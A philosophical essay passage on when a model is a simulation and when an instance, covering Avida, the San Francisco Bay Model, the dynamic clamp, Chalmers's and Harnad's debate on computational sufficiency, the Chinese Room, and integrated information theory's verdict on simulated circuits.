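The researchers ran 50 populations for about 15,900 of the ancestor's generations each, and 23 evolved EQU. In one population they followed closely, EQU first appeared at the 111th genetic change in the winning line of descent. Of those changes, 45 were beneficial, 48 neutral and 18 harmful. The change just before EQU was one of the harmful ones. It destroyed a simpler ability and cut the program's rate of reproduction by more than half. When the researchers reversed it in the first program with EQU, that program lost EQU, so the change was a necessary step on this particular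 path. That program had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of them destroyed EQU.

Lenski and colleagues then ran 50 more populations in which only EQU earned a reward. None of them evolved it, although they produced more different programs on average than the first 50 (21.5 million against 12.2 million). When one or two of the simpler operations went unrewarded, 124 of 360 populations still evolved EQU. So EQU needs some simpler abilities to build on, but no particular one. The team expected critics to say that they had rigged the experiment by rewarding the intermediate steps. They answered that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate steps, and that EQU never evolved without them.

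### Evolution or a model of it?

The philosopher Robert Pennock, who took part in this research, argues in *Models, simulations, instantiations, and evidence* (2007) that Avida is both a simulation of evolution and an instance of it. On his account, one thing simulates another if it captures some relevant property of the other and omits some other property, and which properties are relevant depends on the purpose. Avida has no DNA, cells or sunlight, so it simulates the evolution of organisms. But the theory of natural selection doesn't mention DNA, and Avida's programs meet the three conditions for evolution that Lenski and colleagues quote from Dennett: replication, variation, and competition that leaves some with more descendants than others. Avida's differences from organisms don't stop it from being an instance of evolution, just as the large differences between evolution in plants and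 in animals don't make one a simulation of the other.

One objection is that the researchers decided what would count as success. They did choose the rewards, as a microbiologist chooses the sugar in a flask. But how many descendants a program had, and how much a mutation helped or harmed it, depended on the rest of the program and on its neighbours. A mutation could also destroy a program's ability to copy itself, which could not happen if Avida simply copied the winners.

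Another objection is that the energy and the deaths are make-believe, since "energy" is only a metaphor for processing time. But the programs really do copy themselves. After a program reproduces, the computer's memory holds two sets of instructions instead of one, and any error in the copy is passed on to its own copies. In Chalmers's terms, replication with inherited errors looks like an organizational invariant, since we can change what the instructions are made of without stopping the replication.

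The philosopher Philippe Huneman raises a different difficulty. In nature, selection is always mixed with many other processes, so a simulation of evolution can supply only candidate explanations of the patterns biologists find. That seems right, and it is compatible with Pennock's claim. Avida can be a real case of evolution and still give weak evidence about how the eye evolved. Lenski and colleagues showed that selection can build a complex ability out of simpler ones, sometimes through harmful steps. Showing that it did so in a particular line of animals requires evidence about those animals.

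It also doesn't follow that Avida's programs are alive, although The New Atlantis reported that Pennock found it increasingly difficult to doubt that they are. Dennett's three conditions define evolution by natural selection. If life also requires a body that maintains itself by taking in matter and energy, the programs evolve but are not alive.

### A bay in a warehouse

Scale models, by contrast, often share their target's material. In the 1940s John Reber, a theatrical producer, campaigned for two huge barriers across San Francisco Bay. They would have carried roads and railways and were supposed to turn the northern and southern arms of the bay into freshwater lakes. Nobody could dam the bay to test the plan, so the US Army Corps of Engineers built a concrete model of the bay in a warehouse at Sausalito and filled it with water in 1957.

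One metre in the model represents 1,000 metres horizontally but only 100 metres vertically. The distortion was necessary because much of the bay is less than four metres deep. At a vertical scale of 1:1,000, the water there would have been less than four millimetres deep, and viscosity and surface tension would have overwhelmed the tides. At 1:100, it is up to four centimetres deep. The distortion also makes every slope ten times too steep, so a seabed that drops 1 metre in 20 drops 1 in 2 in the model.

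The other scales follow from the physics of waves. In shallow water, a long wave such as the tide travels at √(g·d), where d is the depth and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At a hundredth of the real depth, the wave travels at a tenth of the real speed. It covers a thousandth of the real distance, so it takes a hundredth of the time. The bay's double tide repeats every 24 hours and 50 minutes, and the model's repeats every 14.9 minutes. Flow is speed times width times depth, so its scale is 1/10 × 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one millionth. A pipe delivering one litre a second therefore represents a river carrying 1,000 cubic metres a second.

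The exaggerated depth also let water through the channels too easily. To slow it down, the engineers set roughly 250,000 copper strips upright in the concrete and adjusted them until the model's tides, currents and saltiness matched measurements from the bay. Only then could they use the model to test Reber's barriers. The tests showed that the barriers would not have produced the usable freshwater lakes Reber had promised and would have disturbed the tides and currents elsewhere. Planners dropped the scheme in the 1960s.

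The model contains some of what it represents. Its water rises and falls, and salt water from the "ocean" slides under fresh water from the "rivers", as in the bay. It only represents other things. For example, pumps, rather than the Moon, raise its tide. So the model is an instance of salt water mixing with fresh, and a simulation of a lunar tide.

### Is the same material better evidence?

The philosopher Francesco Guala and the historian of economics Mary Morgan have argued that experiments have an advantage over simulations because they share a material with their targets. According to Guala, the object in an experiment corresponds to its target at a deep, material level, while the object in a simulation corresponds only formally. Morgan says that the people in an economics experiment are "made of the same stuff as the real world", and that this better justifies conclusions about people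 outside the laboratory. Parke (2014) calls this view the materiality thesis and rejects it in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*.

Parke's main case is another of Richard Lenski's projects, an experiment on bacteria. In February 1988 Lenski's group founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single cell and kept them in identical flasks, and by 2010 the populations had passed 50,000 generations. In three of the twelve, the mutation rate rose about a hundredfold within 10,000 generations. Genes that disable DNA repair had spread because they happened to be in the same cells as useful mutations and the bacteria never exchange genes. The researchers inferred that the same might happen in disease-causing strains of *E. coli* and *Salmonella*.

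In one population of the bacteria, the average cell stayed the same size for 300 generations, grew by more than a quarter in the next 100, and then stayed the same size for another 300. Some palaeontologists see similar long pauses and short bursts in the fossil record. The researchers also suggested that a rare useful mutation sweeping through a population could explain both patterns, as long as the natural population had run out of useful variation and such mutations were rare enough to come one at a time. The bacteria are much more like *Salmonella* than like the fossil animals, but the inference depends on those two conditions and has little to do with what the bacteria are made of.

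The philosopher Wendy Parker argued in 2009 that similarity in the relevant respects is what counts, whether material or formal. In Parker's example, a laboratory tank of air and water shares the weather's materials, but a computer program forecasts tomorrow's weather far better. Parke (2015), in *Experiments, Simulations, and Lessons from Experimental Evolution*, agrees, but grants that shared material is often the best guide when people know little about the target. To find out how a new combination of drugs affects the body, researchers are right to trust trials in mice, and still more in human volunteers, over a computer model of a body they don't yet understand. Parke proposes judging each inference by the relevant similarities and by what the researchers already know.

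Using real salt water both helped and hindered the Bay Model. It helped because nobody had to write down how salt and fresh water mix. But water was too viscous at the model's scale. How turbulent a flow is depends on its Reynolds number, which is its speed times its depth divided by the liquid's viscosity. With a tenth of the speed and a hundredth of the depth, the model's Reynolds number is a thousandth of the bay's. To match it, the engineers would have needed a liquid a thousand times less viscous than water. The shared material reproduced some of the causes and distorted others, and the engineers knew which only because they compared the model with the bay.

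Morgan and Guala are right that laboratory subjects are often instances of what researchers want to know about. But an instance can still be poor evidence, because it may differ from the target in the respect that matters.

### A computed current in a living cell

The dynamic clamp, a technique neuroscientists introduced in the early 1990s, lacks the fairly obvious boundaries of the systems discussed so far. An electrode inside a living neuron measures the voltage, a computer calculates the current that an ion channel would pass at that voltage, and an amplifier sends that current into the cell. This changes the voltage, and the cycle repeats thousands of times a second.

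Unlike in Hodgkin and Huxley's voltage clamp, the voltage is free to move, and the computer calculates the current as their equation does, by multiplying a conductance by a voltage difference. Suppose the computer adds a potassium conductance of 10 nanosiemens, and the potassium current would stop at −80 millivolts. At −60 millivolts the computer draws 10 × 20, or 200, picoamperes out of the cell, and at −70 it draws 100. If the cell already leaks with a conductance of 10 nanosiemens, a steady injected current of 100 picoamperes would normally move its voltage by 10 millivolts. With the computed conductance added, the same current moves it by 5. The voltage responds as if the cell had become twice as leaky, although no new channel has opened.

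In 2008 Lorin Milescu and colleagues used a computer to replace the sodium current in brainstem neurons that fire regularly on their own. They blocked the cells' sodium channels with a drug, which normally stops a neuron from firing, and had the computer supply the missing current. With a sodium model of Hodgkin and Huxley's type, adjusted while the cell was running, the neurons fired at about their usual rate, and the impulses had about their usual shape. Huxley had solved equations of this kind on a hand-cranked machine without producing an impulse, but here the calculation helped to cause real ones.

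Whether the computed channel is a simulation or an instance depends on where we draw the system's boundary. The computer by itself takes in one number and puts out another, and researchers interpret its variables as channels opening and closing. The computer, amplifier and cell together have a voltage-dependent conductance, because a change in voltage reliably changes the current in the right way, and the resulting impulse is real. The computer alone does not produce either, just as a simulated furnace wired to a real heater does not itself warm the house.

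Even the larger system lacks part of the original phenomenon. The current from the electrode consists of whatever ions the electrode contains, so no sodium enters through the blocked channels. The difference matters more for calcium, which triggers other processes inside a cell, including the release of the chemicals that carry signals to the next neuron. A computed calcium current changes the voltage as real calcium would, but it brings in no calcium to trigger them. So the cell with its computed current is an instance of electrical signalling but only simulates calcium entry.

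"Simulation" therefore describes how people use a system. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* cites Paul Humphreys's definition of computer simulation as a method of exploring mathematical models on a computer when there is no analytic solution. This definition concerns how researchers use the machine, so the machine could also be an instance of what they are studying. Miłkowski (2015), in *Evaluating Artificial Models of Cognition*, reports a distinction between simulations that represent their target, such as a weather program, and those that model it directly with physical resources, such as a wind tunnel, where air really flows. He notes that some researchers group computer simulations of cognition with the wind tunnel, and that Dennett compares them to a computer's jazz improvisation, which is informationally indistinguishable from a real one.

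Miłkowski also separates a model's intended focus, the part its makers mean to correspond to the target, from its scaffolding, which only keeps the model running. Spaun, a large model of the brain, runs on software written mostly in Java, but Java isn't meant to correspond to anything in the brain. The makers decide which parts belong to the focus, and they can change their minds without altering the machine. Their intentions don't determine whether salt water sinks under fresh in the Bay Model or whether a blocked neuron fires.

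One thing can therefore be both a simulation and an instance, or either without the other. Lenski's bacteria evolve in their flasks, and they also stand in for animals that died hundreds of millions of years ago. If an engineer used Avida only to breed useful software, the programs would evolve but would not be a simulation, because they would stand for nothing else. The solar-system program that Kane and colleagues ran was a simulation but contained no orbits. So calling a computer model of a brain "just a simulation" describes how people use it, but gives no reason to think that it has no mind.

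## Whether cognition depends only on the pattern of causes

Chalmers thinks a mind, like a calculator's ability to add but unlike a storm, survives any change of parts that keeps the pattern of causes. If he is right, a computer model with the brain's pattern of causes would have a mind too.

Chalmers defends two theses that are easy to run together. Computational explanation is the thesis that computation provides a general framework for explaining cognition. Computational sufficiency is the thesis that the right computational structure is enough for having a mind. The argument for sufficiency has three premises and a conclusion:

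1. If a physical system implements a computation, its causes follow the pattern that the computation specifies.
2. Some computation specifies the pattern of causes in a person's brain, in enough detail to determine how that person is disposed to behave.
3. Mental properties are organizational invariants, so any system with the same pattern of causes has the same mental properties.
4. Therefore any system that implements that computation has a mind like the person's.

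Premise 1 follows from Chalmers's definition of implementation. It concerns what goes on inside a system, because Chalmers considers behaviour alone weak evidence that something has a mind. A machine that looked up all its answers in a giant table might talk exactly as a person does without having a mind.

Premise 2 assumes that only a finite number of each part's states matter to how the brain works. Voltages vary continuously, so a program that works in steps can only approximate them, and small errors may grow until the simulated person says something the real one did not. Chalmers replies that the brain itself is noisy, so the simulated person will say something the real one might have said if the noise had been slightly different, and that artificial intelligence needs no more than this. The premise would be false if thinking depended on infinitely precise quantities or on physical processes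 no computer can simulate. The physicist Roger Penrose has speculated that quantum gravity involves such processes and plays a part in thought, but Chalmers sees no evidence for this. Harnad accepts that computers can simulate nearly anything, so his disagreement with Chalmers is over premise 3.

### What a belief does and how red looks

Chalmers defends premise 3 separately for two kinds of mental property. Psychological properties, such as belief, learning and perception, are a matter of what the mind does. Someone who believes that it is raining has usually seen or heard the rain, and will take an umbrella if they want to stay dry. Following David Armstrong and David Lewis, Chalmers holds that having this belief just is being in a state that plays this role among one's other states. A silicon copy of the person with the same pattern of causes would have a state with the same role, so it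 would also have the belief, provided it had the right connections to the outside world.

Phenomenal properties concern how things feel, such as the look of red or the throb of a headache. Chalmers doubts that anyone can define these by what they do, so the reasoning about belief does not carry over to them.

Harnad would not concede even the part about belief. It feels like something to think, and he would not say that a system was cognizing if it did everything a thinker does but felt nothing. On that usage, the reasoning about roles shows only that a silicon copy would act as a believer does, so premise 3 depends entirely on what Chalmers can establish about feeling.

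### The colour switch

For feeling, Chalmers (1995) offers a thought experiment in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience. The thought experiment supposes that premise 3 is false and tries to show that something incredible follows.

1. Suppose that two systems have the same pattern of causes but different experiences. A woman looking at an apple has the experience she calls red. Her counterpart, whose brain consists of silicon chips, has the one she would call blue.
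2. Imagine a series of systems between the two, in which surgeons replace more and more of the woman's neurons with chips. Each chip responds to its neighbours just as the old neuron did, so the pattern of causes never changes.
3. Compare the systems at every tenth of the way. Red and blue are so different that ten unnoticeable changes could not lead from one to the other. Somewhere in the series, then, two systems that differ in only a tenth of their parts must have noticeably different experiences.
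4. Take the first system of that pair and give it a silicon copy of the part in which they differ. Add a switch that puts either the neurons or the chips in control.
5. Flip the switch while she looks at the apple. She now matches the second system, apart from some idle neurons, so her experience must change. If someone flips the switch back and forth, the colours will dance before her eyes.
6. The rest of her brain receives the same signals either way. She does not start or lose her train of thought, and she says that nothing has happened.

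Chalmers finds it incredible that a rational, attentive person could miss such a change. He therefore rejects the supposition in step 1 and concludes that experience depends only on the pattern of causes.

The two systems in step 4 can't differ too much, because replacing half the brain might create a new person, who would have no earlier colour to compare with the present one. If the switch replaces only a tenth, the argument still cannot rule out very small differences. Between a dark red and a slightly darker one there may be nine intermediate shades, each indistinguishable from the next, and nobody would expect the woman to notice a change from one shade to the next. Chalmers also admits that colours at the edge of her vision might change without her noticing, but he thinks it would be odd if experience depended on materials there and nowhere else.

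The view that experience depends on materials as well as on the pattern of causes also has an awkward consequence. The molecules in our brains change constantly while our neurons keep working, so the colours we experience may be changing now without our noticing. Someone who thinks experience depends on biology can answer that a neuron with new molecules is still a neuron, whereas a chip is not. Chalmers would then ask why that difference should matter to experience.

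### Doorbells and the edges of objects

Harnad accepts computational explanation but thinks it does not support the claim that computation is sufficient for cognition. Scientists can model nearly any causal system on a computer, whether it is "a galaxy, a gall-bladder or a grain of sand", and a successful model explains how the system works. Astronomers never needed a special computational foundation to study planets. Computational explanation also works for hearts, and nobody infers from this that a computed heart pumps, so it gives no reason to think that a computed mind thinks.

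The philosopher Frances Egan, another commentator in the same set of journal issues, argues that Chalmers's version of computational explanation is too broad. It covers any process that depends on causes, so doorbells and mousetraps would qualify as computing devices (Egan 2012, *Metaphysics and Computational Cognitive Science*). Psychologists usually make the more specific claim that a system computes a particular mathematical function, and that this helps it do something it evidently can do.

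One of Egan's examples is David Marr's theory of how the visual system finds the edges of objects. According to Marr, the visual system computes the Laplacian of the Gaussian, a function that blurs the image slightly and then measures how the change in brightness itself changes from point to point. Suppose the brightness along a row of six points is 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50. Leaving out the blurring, for each of the four inner points we add its two neighbours and subtract twice its own value. The results are 0, 40, −40 and 0, and the edge is where they change from positive to negative.

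Unlike Chalmers's automata, Marr's theory doesn't list hundreds of parts and a rule for each. Egan argues that rewriting such a theory in that form would add structure it does not have. The success of theories like Marr's shows that it helps to know which function a system computes. But a great many different patterns of causes could compute the same function, so this success is weak evidence for premise 3.

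Harnad is right that the one thesis does not support the other, but Chalmers does not rely on it for that. Chalmers agrees that a computation of digestion does not digest anything. He claims that minds are different, and the evidence for that has to come from premise 3. In 2011 he added a note that limits computational explanation to the mechanical side of the mind, so that if a mechanism explains some cognitive process, a computation can explain it too. *The Varieties of Computation* (2012), his reply to the twelve commentaries, distinguishes several kinds of computation, which leaves room for the kind that interests Egan.

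### Causes that are real but may be the wrong ones

Harnad's objection that a model represents causes without having them applies most clearly to equations on paper. Chalmers agrees that a program is only a string of symbols, but answers that a computer running it is a physical system in which voltages affect one another much as neurons do. Harnad doesn't deny this, but holds that the computer has the wrong causes to produce a mind, just as a computer simulating an orbit has the wrong causes to produce an orbit.

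Which causes are the right ones depends on what kind of property cognition is. Chalmers argues that the definition of a hurricane mentions wind, but no physical ingredient has such an obvious place in the definition of a mind. Harnad replies that we should expect this even if minds did require a physical ingredient, because nobody but the thinker could tell that it was missing. His reply explains why we might overlook such an ingredient, but it gives no reason to believe that one exists. Chalmers, however, can't infer much from the lack of an obvious one.

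Harnad proposes "dynamism", the view that some physical process may be essential to cognition and that synthetic devices might have it. He does not rely on "neuralism", his name for the view that the brain's own chemistry is essential. In this respect he requires less than Searle, who holds that a mind needs whatever causal powers the brain has.

### Eyes and limbs

Suppose engineers built a robot that could do everything a person can do, and nobody could tell it from a person over a whole lifetime. Harnad agrees that it would fully explain how people are able to do these things, whether it worked "via secretions or computations". But the robot would need sensors and moving parts, because it must respond to light and push things, and manipulating symbols does neither.

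That leaves open whether everything between the camera and the arm could be a computer. Harnad finds this as unlikely as a heart made of a computer with some plumbing at either end, because he thinks that sensing and moving are most of what the brain does "through and through". He expects the successful robot to be a hybrid. For example, the brain has maps of the visual field in which neighbouring points stay neighbours, and Harnad thinks physical layouts like these may play a part. He still regards the question as empirical.

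Chalmers assumes the opposite answer in his story of gradual replacement. A single chip among neurons needs tiny converters, which turn electrical and chemical signals into digital ones and back. Once chips have replaced two neighbouring neurons, the surgeons can remove the converters between them. At the end, the only converters left connect the chips to the body, so the silicon person is a computer with sensors and limbs attached.

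Chalmers says premise 3 would survive even if no chip could do a neuron's job, because it concerns only systems that do share the brain's pattern of causes. He is right, but sufficiency would then lose much of its interest. If the reason were that no computation could capture what neurons do, premise 2 would also fail. The objection from the brain's maps is weaker. If their layout matters only because it determines which cells affect which others, the pattern of causes already includes it.

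### Whether the switch proves anything

Harnad's main objection to the dancing colours argument is that it assumes what it sets out to prove. Chalmers stipulates that the woman's brain works in the same way whichever circuit is in control, so she will say the same things whatever happens to her experience. Harnad asks us to imagine a switch between a state with feeling and one without. The person says "I am feeling" in both states, because the stipulation allows no other words, but the statement is true only in the first.

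Chalmers had written that if noticing were anything other than a change in how the system works, it would be "a thin event indeed". Harnad sees no reason to think so. In his view, the difference between feeling and not feeling could be as great as that between day and night and still have no effect on what anyone says or does. Harnad does not believe that people could have unfeeling doubles, but he says a stipulation cannot rule them out.

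Chalmers does not rely on the stipulation alone. He also claims that a rational and attentive person can notice large changes in experience, and he says that the argument shows the unwelcome consequences of his opponents' position without conclusively proving his own. The claim about noticing is plausible because people usually notice when the light turns from red to blue. But whenever anyone has noticed such a change, their brain activity had changed too. Nobody has yet changed the brain's material while keeping its activity the same, so we cannot tell from ordinary experience what would happen in that case.

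Performing the experiment would not help. Chalmers writes that there is no point in trying it, because we already know that the subject will report seeing red throughout, yet he also suggests that this report would be hard to dispute as evidence. Harnad has the stronger argument. The subject would give the same report whether or not the colour had changed, so the report could not support either answer.

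### A mind half replaced

Harnad's reply works best when the switch turns feeling off completely, because then there is nobody left to be mistaken. It works less well when the person goes on having experiences. Chalmers has a companion argument about this second case. He originally thought it the weaker of his two arguments, but Mogensen (2025) reports in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers now thinks it is the stronger.

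Suppose that the woman's silicon counterpart has no experiences, and that surgeons replace her neurons one at a time while she watches a basketball game. Perhaps her experience vanishes suddenly when they replace one neuron. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe, because nature has no other breaks of that kind. Or perhaps it fades, so that halfway through she sees the players' bright red shirts as dull pink and hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble. She will still exclaim at the colours and complain about the noise, so she will be conscious and fully rational but wrong about nearly everything she feels.

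Searle suggested that a patient in this position might know what was happening, and would want to cry out that she was going blind while hearing her own voice calmly describe a red object. Chalmers answers that there is nowhere in her head for such a thought to occur, since her remaining neurons are doing what they did before and nobody supposes that the chips are producing her panic. This seems right unless beliefs can be independent of everything that happens in the brain.

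Some real patients are wrong about their experience, such as people with Anton syndrome, who are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers sets them aside because their reasoning is damaged, while the woman's is working normally. The philosopher Ned Block objects that it begs the question to call her normal merely because her brain has the usual pattern of causes. If her judgments about her own experience are all false, something has gone wrong with her, and Chalmers's opponents would predict that the pattern doesn't show it.

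It is also possible to deny that sudden disappearance would be strange. Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Manolo Martínez offer an equation in which a smooth cause has an abrupt effect:

dH/dt = L·H + H³ − H⁵

H is how vivid the experience is, and L rises and falls with the number of active neurons. When L is 0, H can stay steady at 1. As L falls, this steady value falls too, reaching about 0.71 at L = −0.25. Below that, the only steady value is zero, and the experience ends. Mogensen replies that they give no reason to think vividness obeys this equation. H also passes through every value between 0.71 and zero on its way down, however quickly it falls.

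Mogensen's own answer is that the half-replaced woman may be neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious. If an experience is a particular pattern of activity across a whole brain, and it has to be a brain, then her case is like that of a bronze statue of Aristotle that a sculptor replaces with gold, a speck at a time. At some point nobody could say whether the statue was still a bronze, but it would never be a bronze of someone else. Likewise, as the chips multiply, it becomes unclear whether the woman still has her experience of bright shirts, but she never has a different experience of dull ones. So no one in the series is definitely conscious and also wrong about what she is feeling.

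The proposal needs two controversial assumptions. One is that consciousness can have borderline cases, which Chalmers rejects, although the slow evolution of animals from single cells gives some reason to accept it. The other is that parts of an experience exist only as parts of the whole. Without this assumption, surgeons could replace only a woman's visual neurons and leave her hearing the crowd and seeing nothing, yet insisting that she can see. Mogensen has to say that her hearing becomes as doubtful as her sight, although the surgeons have not touched her auditory neurons. That is hard to accept, but perhaps no harder than what Chalmers asks of opponents who believe in fading. The replacement arguments make it less likely that feeling depends on materials, but someone with independent reasons to think it does can still resist them.

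### Searle's Chinese Room

Searle reached Harnad's conclusion by a different argument. In 1980 he imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside push Chinese writing under the door. Searle, who knows no Chinese, looks up the shapes, follows the rules and pushes other shapes back. The rules are a computer program for conversation, and the answers are so good that the people outside believe they are talking to a Chinese speaker. Searle does everything a computer running the program would do, but he understands none of the conversation. He concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

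Searle's Chinese room example gets around the difficulty that only a thinker can observe its own thinking by putting Searle himself in the thinker's place. The best-known answer, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of the system, as a neuron is one part of a brain, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responded that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system would be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese.

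Chalmers supports the systems reply. He argues that if Searle memorises the rules, two systems share one skull, and Searle need not have the other system's experiences. Chalmers also applies the replacement argument to the room. Tiny demons replace a brain's neurons one by one, then each takes on more jobs until a single demon keeps track of everything with marks on paper. If the pattern of causes survives each step, Chalmers says, the experiences should too, and they belong to the whole arrangement. This assumes that the pattern survives when one worker performs all the steps in turn, which is much less clear than in the case of the chips.

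The systems reply shows that Searle's argument is invalid, because a part can lack what the whole has, but it doesn't show that the room understands Chinese. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) added that anything with a mind "must have causal powers equal to those of the brain", which he regarded as trivial. Chalmers could agree, since he thinks the relevant powers are those of the causal pattern. Searle and Chalmers therefore disagree about premise 3, as Harnad and Chalmers do.

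### Arithmetic, inference, perception and feeling

Premise 3 treats the mind as a single case, but the answer can differ between abilities. Arithmetic is the easiest case. Harnad himself writes that desk calculators carry out numerical algorithms, and would deny only that they feel anything while doing so.

Inference is much the same if it means drawing conclusions by rule. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map without two neighbouring countries matching. Their computer checked well over a thousand arrangements that nobody could have checked by hand. Those checks were steps in the proof itself, so it would be odd to call them a simulation of proving. But the program did not need any understanding of maps. If making an inference includes grasping what the conclusion is about, the pattern inside the machine may not be enough, because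 what a thought is about can depend on the thinker's surroundings. Chalmers allows for this, as he does for knowledge.

Perception depends more directly on the surroundings. A program that finds the edge in the row 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50 has found an edge in a list. With a camera attached, the same calculation can find the edge of a table, and its answer changes when the table moves. So the calculation is an organizational invariant, but seeing the table is not, because seeing also requires light from the table and something that responds to light. Harnad is right about this, and Chalmers concedes most of it by making an exception for the environment. A robot that used its camera to walk around the furniture would perceive the furniture, in the sense in which Chalmers calls perception a psychological property. Whether the furniture looked like anything to the robot is a question about feeling.

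The evidence does not settle whether a silicon copy of a brain would feel what the original felt. The fading argument gives some reason to expect that it would, and the switch adds little to that argument. In his 2011 note, Chalmers claims only that the right computation would be enough for a mind given the actual laws of nature, much as a mass is enough for a gravitational pull. He accepts that one can coherently conceive of a system with the same organization and no feeling. He also doubts that any account of the brain's physical or computational workings could explain why they come with experience. Harnad agrees, because once a theory has listed everything that causes our behaviour, feeling has no causal role left to play. If Chalmers is right about premise 3, a silicon brain would really feel pain, but the engineers who built it would be unable to explain why.

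## Whether a running program has the causal structure it simulates

In Chalmers's story of gradual replacement, the silicon chips affect one another in the same pattern as the neurons they replaced. An ordinary computer simulating a brain instead stores numbers for all the simulated neurons in memory and uses a shared processor to update them, so it has no separate part doing each neuron's job. Someone could accept that the right causal pattern is enough for a mind and still doubt that such a computer has it.

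According to two recent arguments, a simulation lacks something that consciousness requires. A system is conscious in this sense if it feels like something to be that system. One argument applies a mathematical theory of consciousness to a tiny circuit and a computer that simulates it, and the other starts from what a computation is. Neither argument rules out that a computer might one day do everything people can do.

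### Four gates and their simulator

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) compares two systems whose units are each either on or off. One is a circuit of four logic gates, P, Q, R and S. Together the gates have 2⁴, or 16, possible states, so a table with 16 entries gives the circuit's next state for each.

The other is a computer with 117 gates that simulates the first. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, describe how it takes each step:

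1. Four data registers, P′, Q′, R′ and S′, hold the present state of the simulated circuit.
2. Program and instruction registers hold the circuit's table of next states in coded form.
3. A multiplexer, which selects among signals, combines the present state with the table to find the next state.
4. Buffer units hold the result until a clock lets the data registers change.

The computer takes eight updates to simulate one step of the circuit. If the circuit goes from 0110 to 1011, for example, the computer's registers hold 0110 for eight updates and then switch to 1011. Apart from the slower pace, the two systems go through the same sequence of states for as long as they run, which makes them functionally equivalent.

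Findlay and colleagues also tried a second circuit, whose gates follow Rule 110, a rule for rows of cells that are on or off. A cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. The cell will be off if all three are on, all three are off, or only the left-hand neighbour is on, and on otherwise. In a ring of four cells, 0001 becomes 0011 and then 0111. The same computer can simulate this circuit with a different table in its program registers.

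### From the features of experience to a number

Findlay and colleagues compared the systems using integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi created. IIT starts from axioms, which are features that its supporters take to be true of every possible experience, whereas most theories of consciousness start from the brain or from behaviour. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, the theory's postulates are derived from these axioms and describe the physical properties a system needs in order to have those features.

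| Axiom | Every experience | What the physical system must do |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | exists for its own subject | affect itself, whatever it does to its surroundings |
| Information | is one particular experience | pick out a particular cause and effect by being in its present state |
| Integration | is a whole | do this as a whole that does not split into independent parts |
| Exclusion | contains what it contains, no less and no more | consist of a definite set of units |
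| Composition | has a structure | contain smaller groups of units with causes and effects that overlap |

All the postulates concern causes because, as Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022), in *Only what exists can cause*, put it, existing physically means being able to "take and make a difference". Researchers find out what differences a system can make by putting it into each of its possible states and recording what follows. The results form a table of probabilities, with 16 rows for the four-gate circuit and about 1.7 × 10³⁵ for the computer. (Nobody has to write out the second table, because the computer's simple layout allows shortcuts.)

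The next step is to measure how much information cutting a set of units in two would lose. Suppose that two gates, A and B, each copy the other's previous state. If A is on now, B will be on next with probability 1. Cutting the wire from A to B means replacing its signal with a coin toss, which lowers that probability to 0.5, a loss of log₂(1/0.5), or 1 bit. Cutting the wire from B to A causes the same loss. If B copies A but A ignores B, cutting the connection from B to A loses nothing, because B has no effect on A.

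IIT defines a system's integrated information, φs, as the loss from the cut that does the least damage. φs is above zero for a pair of units that copy each other, and zero for a pair in which signals travel only one way or for any longer chain in which signals never return.

Among overlapping sets of units, the one with the highest φs is a complex, and the theory counts only complexes as conscious. Researchers then look for the next complex among the remaining units. For each complex, they list the causes and effects that every subset of its units has within the complex, and how these overlap. This list is the cause-effect structure, which determines what the experience is like. The total strength of the items on the list is Φ, which measures how much consciousness there is.

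| | The four-gate circuit | The 117-gate computer |
|---|---|---|
| φs of the whole system | Above zero | Zero |
| Complexes | One, containing all four gates | 24 small ones |
| Φ | High for a system of its size | At most 6 in each complex |
| Effect of switching to Rule 110 | The cause-effect structure changes substantially | The structures remain simple and much the same |

So by IIT's standards, the simulator lacks any consciousness the circuit may have. Marshall and colleagues argue that a bigger computer of the same design could simulate any system, even a brain, and would still break up into small complexes. They limit this conclusion to computers with the standard layout. Chips that imitate the layout of a nervous system might do better, and they propose to test some. In *Consciousness* (2015), Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch had made a similar point about gravity. A simulated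 giant star doesn't bend space-time around the computer, though the computer itself is as real as a brain and has causal powers of its own.

### What the evidence from brains can support

Some facts about the brain fit IIT well. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex, but people do not need it to be conscious. Its circuits are mostly separate modules in which signals travel one way, so under the theory it has little integrated information. The theory also led to a medical test in which doctors stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex the electrical response is. The test reliably distinguishes conscious from unconscious people, including those in deep sleep or under anaesthetic.

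These findings support a link between consciousness and activity that is both varied and connected. They do not show what would happen in a system that did the same things with different wiring. When a person falls asleep, the brain's integration changes, but so does nearly everything it does, so a theory based on function can also explain the findings. Marshall and colleagues reply that IIT predicted the result before the test existed. This counts in IIT's favor, but the comparison between the circuit and the computer depends on a part of the theory that the test does not examine.

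It is hard to see how anyone could test whether a system's causal structure makes it conscious. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) constructs two three-bit circuits whose internal states correspond one to one and which respond to inputs in the same way. One has feedback and integrated information (Φ) above zero, while the other has no feedback and a Φ of zero. Nobody could tell from outside which was conscious. Harnad raised the same difficulty about a colour switch, in which a woman says the same thing whether or not her experience has changed.

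The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the axioms, and on the step from each axiom to its postulate. It is plausible that every experience is a whole, but someone who accepts this can still ask why the physical counterpart of that wholeness should be a high φs, when other measures of unity are possible. Exclusion raises a harder question, because IIT infers from the definite limits of my visual field that only one of several overlapping systems can be conscious. Kanai and Ma do not accept this step. They allow that a system might be conscious at more than one scale at once, so a simulation could have an experience of its own, whether or not the gates underneath are conscious.

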